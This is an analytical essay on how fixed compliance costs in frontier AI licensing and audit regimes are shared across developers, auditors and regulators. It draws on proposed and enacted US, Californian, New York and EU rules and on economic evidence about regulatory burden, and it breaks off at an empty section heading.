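# Fixed costs and economies of scale in AI licensing and audit regimes

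## What licensing and audits cost, and which developers are covered

Licensing and audit regimes for artificial intelligence subject the companies building the most capable AI systems to outside checks. Under a licensing regime, a company needs official permission for certain activities, such as developing or auditing a frontier model (a general-purpose model near the limit of what the technology can do). Under an audit regime, an outside body checks a developer's safety practices or its models, and the developer may also need a licence. Both regimes require spending on specialist staff, test suites, secure facilities and the drafting of regulations before the first review can take place.

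The burden of that setup cost on each company depends partly on how many companies share it. Legislators have so far targeted the few developers whose computing power, spending or revenue exceeds a coverage threshold. A sum that would be trivial when split among thousands of banks may be substantial when split among five or ten AI companies. Some critics argue that fixed compliance costs favour the largest developers, while supporters of thresholds reply that small firms escape most of the burden. Others would have competing private auditors, or a public evaluator, pay for the setup and spread the cost.

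### Three layers of cost

Developers, auditors and regulators all spend money on oversight. Each has some costs that arise once, some every year and some with each new model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a federal bill on oversight, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in July 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the co-sponsors. Congress has not passed it, but its clauses are unusually concrete and can be used to itemise what each party would have to buy.

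A developer's one-time spending under the bill starts with a frontier AI framework, a public document on how the company identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping with a weapon, by acting unsupervised in ways that would be criminal in a person, or by evading control. Writing the framework probably costs less than putting it into practice, which requires tests for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), a process for responding to incidents and senior staff who are accountable for all of it. Every year after that, the developer must review the framework, pay a third party to audit its compliance, renew its registration and pay a fee. It must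 also send the government a summary of the risks from its own internal use of models, by default every three months. For each new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release.

The very largest companies would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The IVO would report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether they suffice. The developer would also have to file its own report within 30 days of receiving the IVO's. A company on that schedule would need a standing compliance team, whether or not it released a model that year.

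An auditor has to spend money before it has any clients. To get an IVO licence under H.R. 9925, an organisation must demonstrate independence from the AI industry and submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, its procedure for corrective action, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. The plan must also explain how the methods will keep pace with changes in model development. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the regime, must revoke a licence once technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete. An auditor therefore has to pay every year to keep its test suite valid, in addition to the cost of building it.

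An auditor's spending on each client goes mostly to skilled labour: reading unredacted records, questioning staff, examining systems, and writing a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new information invalidates an earlier finding. Under the bill, a developer may require its compliance auditor to review sensitive material on the developer's premises and copy nothing. Each developer then bears part of the cost of a secure facility that the auditor could otherwise have shared among clients. California is considering a stronger version. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations by November 16, 2026 on requiring large frontier developers to embed IVOs in their laboratories. Staff embedded at one company cannot work at another at the same time, so embedding would raise the cost of each review more than the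 cost of setting up.

The regulator's one-time work is largely rule-writing. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs and criteria for deciding when a modification to a model is substantial, all within 180 days of enactment. A confidential channel for incident reports would have to open by the same deadline. Yearly tasks would include reviewing the framework rules, keeping a public list of registered developers and reporting to Congress. The office would also have to review every incident report a developer files, and might have to decide whether a company has blacked out too much of an audit, so some of its workload would vary with events.

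Budget figures for this layer vary widely. According to GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*, the California Department of Justice sought $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding for its duties under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, and estimated consulting services at about $250,000 a year. A summer federal AI bill that Obernolte co-wrote would give a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. The sums are not directly comparable, because California's request covers one department's part in enforcing a disclosure law, while the federal centre would develop and test safety rules and monitor the whole industry. They suggest that the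 size of the shared cost depends heavily on the job legislators give the office.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

A fixed cost is one that does not change with some quantity, so the term is unclear until the speaker names that quantity. In arguments about AI oversight, the quantity may be the developer's size, the number of clients an auditor has, or the number of developers a law covers.

A cost is fixed with respect to firm size when a small company pays about as much as a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety framework and its upkeep cost any developer $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual sales and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. Covering more developers under the same law does not change these percentages, because each developer writes and runs its own framework.

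An auditor's test suite costs the same whether two developers hire the auditor or six, so the auditor's average cost per client falls as it gains clients. The number of developers the law covers affects this average only through how many of them hire that auditor. Ten developers that all hire one auditor share the cost of one test suite, but if they split evenly between two auditors, there are two suites to pay for and only five developers to share the cost of each.

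Writing the rules is a fixed cost for the regulator. An Under Secretary would need much the same licensing regulations for five companies as for fifty, so the cost per developer falls when legislators widen coverage.

People in this debate often switch between these meanings. Critics say compliance costs are hardest on small firms because they are fixed with respect to firm size. When advocates reply that wider coverage would dilute the fixed costs, they mean costs that are fixed with respect to the number of covered developers. Both can be right, since they have different expenses in mind, but the reply does not answer the objection. A single payment can also be fixed in one sense and variable in another. The annual compliance audit in H.R. 9925 is a variable cost for the auditor, because each additional client means another audit. For developers it is closer to fixed with respect to firm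 size, because a company with $60 million in revenue has to buy an audit just as a company with $60 billion does, though the larger one would presumably pay more because it has more models and staff to examine.

### The average cost of a review

The relation between coverage and cost per developer fits in one line:

average cost = F/n + v

F is the yearly shared cost, n is the number of covered developers, and v is the cost of reviewing one of them. F includes only costs that don't change with n, such as the regulator's office, or a test suite if a single body does all the reviews. The formula excludes a developer's internal compliance work because no other company shares it. One-time spending enters F as a yearly amount. For example, a $30 million setup that lasts five years adds $6 million a year, ignoring interest. Yearly running costs of $14 million would then bring F to $20 million.

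The following figures are invented for illustration. They take F as $20 million and v as $2 million.

| Covered developers (n) | Share of F for each | Cost of own review (v) | Average cost | Total for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million | $30 million |
| 10 | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million | $40 million |
| 30 | about $0.7 million | $2 million | about $2.7 million | $80 million |
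| 200 | $0.1 million | $2 million | $2.1 million | $420 million |

The average cost per developer falls quickly at first and then slowly. Adding one developer saves each existing one F/n − F/(n+1), or F/(n(n+1)). Going from 5 developers to 6 saves each of the five about $667,000 a year, while going from 30 to 31 saves each of the thirty about $22,000. The average never drops below v, the cost of a developer's own review, and the total cost rises with every developer added. The shared setup accounts for half of the average when n = F/v, which is ten developers in this example. It accounts for more than half when there are fewer developers and less than half when there are more.

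If a developer's yearly assessment costs a and each model it releases costs b to review, then v = a + mb for a developer that releases m models. If a is $0.8 million and b is $0.4 million (again invented figures), v is $2 million for three models, as in the table, and $3.2 million for six. Frequent releases can therefore raise the cost per developer even as coverage grows. The formula also assumes that F stays constant as n rises and that every developer pays an equal share, and neither may be true of a real regime.

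### Which developers the rules cover

The value of n depends on legal definitions, which differ between laws. The table shows the law as of the start of December 2026.

| Rule | Who falls under it | Subject of the review or disclosure | Reviewer or recipient | Start and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | The public and state agencies; no compulsory outside audit | In force since January 2026 |
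| California SB 813 | AI auditors that apply for IVO status | The auditor's expertise, methods and independence | Government Operations Agency | Takes effect January 1, 2027; criteria due May 1, 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts audits necessary for compliance with state law | The auditor's registration details and conduct | Government Operations Agency | Registry due December 1, 2027; compulsory from January 1, 2029 |
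| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Registration from November 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU; extra duties where training took more than 10^25 operations | Technical documentation for all; evaluations, risk mitigation and incident reports for the largest models | The provider itself, under supervision by the European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
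| H.R. 9925, large developers | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own framework | An independent third party | One year after enactment; not law |
| H.R. 9925, very large developers | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate | A licensed IVO | Up to one year after the first IVO with capacity gets its licence; not law |

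California addresses AI developers and their auditors in separate laws. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework, as well as a transparency report with each new model, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A second analysis for the Legislature says that smaller frontier developers owe a report with fewer requirements, and that amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, concern auditors. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state, according to the text of the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, calls that bill's framework voluntary.

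A developer may still want an audit, because a court hearing a claim of harm may treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Mondaq's account of the two laws suggests that developers could also save money, because SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already commissioned under similar standards. The rules are stricter for auditors. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes an annual registration fee and a ban on unregistered auditors from 2029. Newsom's executive order moved up the agency's preparations for both laws. The original deadlines were January 1, 2028 for the IVO criteria and January 1, 2029 for the registry.

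New York's law imposes duties similar to those in SB 53 but also charges the developers it covers a levy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal bill, H.R. 9925, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, classes Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related frontier-safety statute. H.R. 9925 would displace such state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The European rules cover the smallest developers, since every provider of a general-purpose model must produce some documentation, and the higher tier begins at a tenth of the 10^26 operations that H.R. 9925 uses to define a frontier model.

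To fall under a federal tier, a developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test. Both tests cover the preceding 36 months rather than one year, and both include affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group may pass the revenue test on its parent's sales. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2026. Its rules would cover any developer of very large models with either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion.

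Three hypothetical companies, each with a model trained above the computing line, show how much coverage depends on these details. A laboratory with no product or revenue that spends $2 billion a year meets Anthropic's thresholds but falls outside the large tier of H.R. 9925, and it would owe only the lighter report in California. A company with $20 million in yearly revenue and $500 million in yearly spending reaches the federal large tier because its three-year totals are $60 million and $1.5 billion, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's thresholds. A third company earns $2 billion and spends $3 billion a year, or $6 billion and $9 billion over three years. It must buy the annual compliance audit under H.R. 9925 but doesn't need an IVO, because its three-year spending is $1 billion too low.

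One bill can thus produce two values of n, a larger one for the compliance audit and a smaller one for the IVO assessment. These numbers may rise over time as companies grow into a tier, or fall if the Under Secretary raises the thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary has no power to lower the thresholds.

H.R. 9925 was introduced and referred to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its prospects changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on January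 3, 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies opportunities for bipartisan legislation but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

Few of these measures require developers to hold a licence. Most require them to disclose information or submit to audits, and when a measure requires a licence, it is usually for the auditor. H.R. 9925 bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without a current registration and a paid fee. However, the developer registers by filing a statement of ownership and contacts, which doesn't need official approval. The government could halt a model only by issuing an emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

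A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, comes closer to a licence. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that his American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a covered model before release. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such a review. By contrast, President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 sets up voluntary government access to models before release and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

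The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is also voluntary. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. A signatory that hires an auditor will pay for the work as it would under a statute, but one that delays or withdraws faces no legal penalty. An auditor deciding whether to build a test suite therefore cannot count on all six companies as clients.

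## The view that fixed compliance costs favour the largest developers

Critics of AI licensing and audits argue that compliance costs are largely the same for small and large firms, and so would discourage new developers, leave the market to existing ones and give those companies a reason to lobby for regulation. If the critics are right, a law meant to restrain the most powerful AI companies could protect them from competition.

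### From a fixed cost to a concentrated market

A fixed compliance cost C reduces the profit margin of a company with revenue R by C/R. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, simulated the effect on two AI companies that differ only in size. Both initially pay $200,000 in fixed compliance costs plus 5 percent of revenue. The start-up, with $2 million in revenue, has an operating margin of 13 percent, and the larger company, with $20 million, has a margin of 22 percent. When the fixed cost triples to $600,000, the start-up's margin falls to −7 percent and the larger company's to 20 percent.

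This result follows from the assumptions, since an extra $400,000 is 20 percent of $2 million and 2 percent of $20 million. Wu and Liu call the larger company a tech giant, but its revenue is one twenty-fifth of the threshold for the main duties of California's SB 53. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same increase would cut the margin by 0.002 of a percentage point. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not measure the size of actual compliance costs.

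A fixed compliance cost also sets the minimum revenue a company needs to enter the market profitably. A company with an annual compliance cost of C and a profit margin of m before that cost breaks even when its annual revenue reaches C/m. For example, if compliance costs $5 million a year and the margin is 10 percent, the company needs $50 million in annual revenue. Founders who don't expect to grow that large may never start, or may sell early to a bigger company. AI developers also typically spend for years before they earn much. Four years of compliance at $5 million a year would add $20 million to what the founders must raise before their first sale.

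Market concentration follows more slowly. Established companies that can afford to comply stay in business, so the market may look unchanged in the first year. Over time some companies fail or merge, and if fewer newcomers replace them, the survivors hold a larger share.

An established company could therefore profit from a rule that costs it money. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs a large developer $50 million a year but keeps out rivals that would have taken $200 million of its sales. At a 40 percent margin, the developer earns $80 million on the sales it keeps, $30 million more than the rule costs it. It would have a reason to lobby for the rule even if the rule did not improve safety.

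The calculation doesn't prove that any company lobbies for this reason, because a company worried about catastrophic accidents might support the same rule. When OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance said within days that he was uneasy about frontier companies asking for rules. However, OpenAI wanted the rules to target a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and a company trying to burden start-ups would probably want them covered too. Rules limited to the top of the market could still help the largest developer against the next largest, but the difference in C/R between those two is much smaller than between either of them and a start-up.

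### The case against licensing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) applied the concern about concentration to AI when licensing proposals first attracted wide attention. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they objected to schemes under which only licensed organisations could build state-of-the-art models. They doubted that a government could enforce such a scheme, because a malicious developer would train a model without a licence, and detecting this would require surveillance of data centres. That surveillance would have to keep expanding, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. They noted that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time, cost less than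 $1 million to train. They allowed that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would delay the problem by a few years at most.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a market of a few licensed developers would be dangerous in itself. When thousands of applications run on the same model, one security flaw can expose all of them. A job applicant whom the model scores badly could be rejected by every employer that uses it. The developers would also gain influence over the limits of acceptable speech and the opinions people pick up from chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, and that licensed companies might dismiss outside critics as uninformed. They preferred that a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits build and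 evaluate advanced models.

The two parts of this case are in some tension, because if training is too cheap to police, a licensing law will not keep the number of developers small for long. They are compatible if law-abiding newcomers stay out of the market while others ignore the law, as Narayanan and Kapoor roughly expect malicious developers to do. Their argument also depends mainly on the government deciding who may build models, and less on compliance costs. Licensing only five companies concentrates the market even if applying is free, whereas a compulsory audit does so only if some capable developers cannot afford it or cannot find an auditor.

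In 2026, critics of H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, extended the argument from licences to audits. They warned that assessment by a licensed IVO could become a condition of competing, which would favour the companies best able to obtain it. A large developer can keep an auditor on retainer, maintain a compliance department and absorb months of delay, but a laboratory of a dozen engineers cannot, even if it has a better training method. A shortage of auditors would make the small laboratory wait longer. The critics also feared that assessors would treat the practices of today's leading laboratories as the only responsible way to work, so that a newcomer with a different approach would have to imitate them.

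The dozen engineers are a poor example, because a laboratory of that size would normally fall far below the thresholds for the IVO requirement. The critics acknowledge that the bill has tiers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, also said that it does not regulate every developer in the same way, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The concern about imitation is harder to dismiss, because standards written around today's leaders would still apply to a challenger once it grew into a tier, and that burden would not appear in a compliance budget.

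### Evidence from older regulations

The closest precedent for a compulsory audit is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate accounting. It requires public companies to assess their internal financial controls, and many must also have an outside auditor attest to the assessment. Small companies could delay compliance if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Companies just below the cutoff should resemble those just above it in most respects other than the rule, so a difference between the two groups can be attributed to compliance.

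Iliev found that section 404 made reported earnings more conservative, as its designers intended, but that the costs of compliance reduced the market value of small firms on balance. *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), a blog post by Sequence Inc., cites an early study of the section which found that audit fees had effectively doubled, though that figure is for public companies in general.

The comparison is most reliable for companies close to the cutoff, according to a post about later research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog at Columbia Law School. Even there, companies may keep their public float low to avoid the rule, and then those on either side of the cutoff are no longer alike. Iliev's result is good evidence that a compulsory audit can cost a small company more than its investors think the audit is worth. It doesn't measure the burden on large companies or show that fewer companies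 were founded.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) compared companies of all sizes in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. The main challenge was to measure compliance spending, which firms rarely report. The researchers rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation, then combined the ratings with US government survey data on occupations and wages at about 1.2 million establishments from 2002 to 2014. This gave them the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance work, which averaged between 1.34 and 3.33 percent, depending on how broadly they defined such work.

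The share spent on compliance rises until a firm has about 500 employees and then declines. At its peak, it is about 47 percent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than in the largest, which implies that the share is about a quarter higher in the largest firms than in the smallest. The same pattern appears among firms that operate in a single state. It also appears in more than 14 million job advertisements, where mid-sized firms ask for more compliance skills than small or large firms do for the same occupation.

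Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions and lighter rules for small firms, and the decline to economies of scale. Larger firms employ more compliance specialists, who can do the work more efficiently. Specialists' share of compliance spending is almost three times as large at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. They found no evidence that uneven enforcement plays a sizable role.

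These findings suggest a narrower version of the incumbency argument. The company at the greatest disadvantage may be a challenger that has outgrown the exemptions but cannot yet keep specialists fully occupied, rather than the smallest start-up. The data cannot settle how compliance costs affect entry, because they cover only existing firms and do not separately capture the one-time cost of learning the rules and building a compliance system. Trebbi and colleagues cite two industry studies that offer more relevant evidence. One found that air-quality rules sharply reduced the formation of new plants in New York State between 1980 and 1990, and the other found that drug regulation had large negative effects on small pharmaceutical companies.

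The best direct evidence on concentration comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on May 25, 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites and record the vendors each site contacted, connecting as if from France so that the GDPR applied.

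One week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors and the vendor market was 17 percent more concentrated. Three-quarters of the fall in use came within two days of the deadline, so an unrelated trend is unlikely to explain it. Both measures returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration rose by 25 percent at first and was still 6 percent above its earlier level at that point.

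Websites dropped smaller vendors and kept Google and Facebook, perhaps because the large vendors offered better products or seemed legally safer. This cause differs from the one in the incumbency argument, because rules can concentrate a market through customers' choices even when small suppliers can afford to comply. Something similar could happen if businesses came to prefer AI models from developers with a long record of clean audits. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether the large vendors used their stronger position to charge more. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, so the rebound may partly reflect weak enforcement. Vendor use had been growing for years and the researchers had no clean control group, so they trusted the results from the first weeks more than the year-end figures.

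### Cost estimates for AI rules

The most widely used estimates for AI come from a 2021 study by Andrea Renda and colleagues, prepared to support the European Commission's impact assessment of its proposed AI Act. They estimated the cost of bringing one high-risk AI product into compliance. High-risk products could harm people's safety or fundamental rights, and under the proposal they would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy, human oversight and information for users. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a Frontier Economics study for the UK government, lists the inputs for each product as about 343 hours of staff time, a fifth of a full-time post and €5,500 in other spending. A new conformity assessment, the procedure that certifies the product, requires another 150 hours and €18,200 in fees.

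The European study put compliance at €29,277 a year for a product that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17 percent of the development cost. Much of the dispute has been about that percentage. Wu and Liu, who run the autonomous-driving start-up PerceptIn, consider it far too low. Their own deployments cost an average of $344,000 in compliance, 2.3 times the roughly $150,000 spent on research and development. In one European city, officials asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. Each answer led to further questions, and the work took 400 person-days instead of the 20 the company had budgeted.

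These figures measure something different from the European estimate, so they cannot refute it. PerceptIn's costs include a test site in China and a marketing campaign in Japan intended to win officials' confidence. The company also has an interest in the debate, and its vehicles raise physical safety questions that most software doesn't. Its experience is more useful as a warning about uncertainty, because a small company can plan for a known fee but may not survive a review that takes 20 times the expected effort.

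Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, criticised the Commission's assessment on different grounds. According to Frontier Economics, he thought it was too narrow because it left out the effects on small and medium-sized companies and on investment. Frontier Economics shared the concern and built a model that included both effects.

The 17 percent figure also applies only to high-risk products, and Frontier Economics estimated that about 8 percent of UK AI firms would face the high-risk requirements under rules like the EU's. The percentage depends on the product's development cost as well. The estimate counts hours and fees for each product, so the same €29,277 would be 0.17 percent of the cost of a product that took €17 million to develop.

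Using the European inputs and UK wages, Frontier Economics put the compliance cost of a high-risk product at £33,906 for small and medium-sized firms and £28,252 for large ones. The table uses Frontier's figures for the number of firms, their revenue and their products to compare the cost with 2020 revenue by firm size, on the assumption that all of a firm's products are high-risk.

| Firm size | Firms | Average revenue | Products per firm | Compliance cost per firm | Share of one year's revenue |
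|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,240 | £1.8 million | 2 | £68,000 | 3.8% |
| Medium | 206 | £7.8 million | 5 | £170,000 | 2.2% |
| Large | 59 | £68 million | 10 | £283,000 | 0.4% |

Compliance costs as a share of revenue are about nine times as high for a small firm as for a large one. Most of the gap arises because a large firm earns nearly eight times as much from each product. The rest comes from an assumption, based on interviews, that large firms already have assessment procedures they can reuse. The product counts are also assumptions. In this model the cost is fixed for each product, so a large firm pays more in total than a small one but less relative to its revenue.

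Frontier Economics called its results indicative and concluded that banning certain AI products would reduce the market's value far more than compliance costs would. It added that greater consumer trust could offset some of the losses. The UK government's *UK AI Regulation Impact Assessment* later estimated the cost of a lighter approach, in which existing regulators follow non-statutory principles, at £203.4 million in present value over ten years. This total provides little information about the gap between small and large firms.

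California's economists explicitly assumed a fixed cost when they assessed proposed rules for businesses covered by the state's privacy law. According to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, they allowed each business 120 hours at $56.40 an hour to complete its first-year risk assessments, or about $6,800 regardless of the company's size. If larger companies need more hours because they have more systems to assess, this method overstates the disadvantage to small companies.

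### From small firms to frontier developers

None of these estimates measures what a frontier developer spends on compliance. The companies Iliev studied were worth tens of millions of dollars, the average large firm in the UK model has £68 million in revenue, and the European figures concern finished products rather than the training of general-purpose models. The mechanism should also apply to frontier developers, but its strength depends on how large compliance costs are relative to their other costs.

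A company that only just meets the tests for a large developer in H.R. 9925 would have $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, or about $17 million and $333 million a year. If compliance cost $5 million a year, an invented figure, that would equal 30 percent of its revenue but 1.5 percent of its spending. Such a company depends on investors' money, so the share of spending is a better guide to whether it can continue. Investors willing to fund most of the $333 million a year are unlikely to withdraw over another $5 million.

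Measuring compliance costs as a share of revenue exaggerates how much they deter new developers at the frontier, where computing power and skilled staff are much larger barriers. Compliance costs would have to be several times higher before they determined who could compete, and they could fall if AI tools take over some of the paperwork. The argument that fixed costs favour the largest developers is stronger for small developers and for companies that build products on other firms' models, but few of the American frontier laws place their main duties on such companies.

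Delay could matter more than fees. The company in the example spends about $28 million a month, so if it had to wait 60 days (the longest review in Representative Gottheimer's bill) for permission to release a model, it would spend about $55 million. That equals eleven years of the hypothetical compliance cost, though the actual loss would be smaller because staff and computers could do other work. A larger developer would spend more over the same 60 days but could keep selling its existing models, while the challenger might have nothing else to sell. On these figures, the incumbency argument is stronger against mandatory review before release than against a yearly audit that does not delay release.

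## The view that coverage thresholds keep the burden small

Supporters of coverage thresholds accept that a fixed compliance cost is harder on a small company than on a large one, so they propose leaving small companies out. If a law covers only developers with very large revenue or spending, even an expensive review takes up a small share of each one's budget, and a start-up pays little or nothing until it has grown.

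### A small share of a large budget

Suppose a yearly audit costs $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, the level at which the main duties begin in California, New York and Illinois. It is 0.02 percent at $5 billion and 0.002 percent at $50 billion. A larger developer would probably pay more, but one with $50 billion in revenue would have to pay $100 million to spend the same share as one with $500 million.

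The table adds two costlier requirements, also invented.

| Yearly revenue | $1 million audit | $10 million review | $50 million compliance programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

If a regime covers only developers that spend at least T, a requirement that costs C can take at most C/T of a covered developer's spending. With a threshold of $1 billion, for example, a $1 million audit takes no more than 0.1 percent. This limit applies only to the quantity that the threshold measures. A spending threshold does not limit the audit's cost as a share of revenue, and a covered developer may have no revenue at all.

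The added cost may also be lower than the full cost of compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before it passed SB 53, points out that developers already produce much of the information a transparency law would require. Governments can reduce the cost further by not requiring duplicate reports. At least one large developer seems to find audits tolerable. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, the first state law to require yearly third-party audits of large frontier developers. The endorsement is weak evidence, since a company may also support a rule because it costs its rivals more.

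In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to a more demanding requirement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In industries such as nuclear power, a regulator must approve a safety case before licensing a facility. Preparing a safety case often costs a developer more than showing that it has followed a list of rules, and the regulator has to judge each case individually. Buhl and colleagues divide the developer's cost into risk management and documentation. Only developers whose risk management falls short of a reasonably high standard have to pay to improve it, and templates and industry guidance can make the documentation cheaper.

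Buhl and colleagues argue that these costs are acceptable at the frontier because the covered developers are few and rich. With few developers in scope, the extra compliance cost falls on few companies, and the regulator spends less on enforcement and can review each case more promptly and thoroughly. Frontier development is so expensive that the companies doing it can probably afford the reviews. They conclude that the costs "seem bearable", a judgment based on features of the industry rather than on measured costs. They also say it is unclear whether the number of frontier developers will stay so small.

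*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the few companies capable of frontier training runs carry them out only once or twice a year. That keeps the burden low if each run leads to one review. But a developer that substantially modifies its models every few months could face many more reviews under a law that counts each modification as a new model.

Covering fewer developers reduces the total cost of a regime but can raise the cost to each, since fewer companies share the cost of setting it up. The argument for thresholds therefore depends on the covered companies being able to afford the regime, not on the regime being cheap.

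### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) develop the idea furthest in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They propose that frontier AI laws apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems.

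A high spending threshold spares start-ups and so reduces the pressure towards market concentration. It also lets a government with few technical experts focus on the developers that matter most. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this with HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users of AI systems that affect access to jobs, banking and other services. They suggest that an employer advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Each assessment might have cost only a modest amount, but a great many businesses would have had to pay for one.

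A law that regulates companies could also require fewer reviews than one that regulates models. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their systems, so a law that requires a disclosure for each new model has to define "new". Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could instead report at regular intervals on the capabilities it has found and the precautions it has taken. It would file extra reports only when a decision was likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. The cost would then depend less on the number of releases.

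Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. US law regulates many banks according to features of the company, such as its size. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. Some of the AI risks Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret or sabotage by an employee, do not come from any model's properties.

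The proposal limits how many companies are covered but not how demanding their duties can be. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open, describing a range from simple disclosure to site licences and continuous inspections like those for nuclear power plants. If the duties cost $100 million a year, they would consume as much as 10 percent of a covered developer's AI spending, even with a $1 billion threshold.

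### Compute, spending and revenue as triggers

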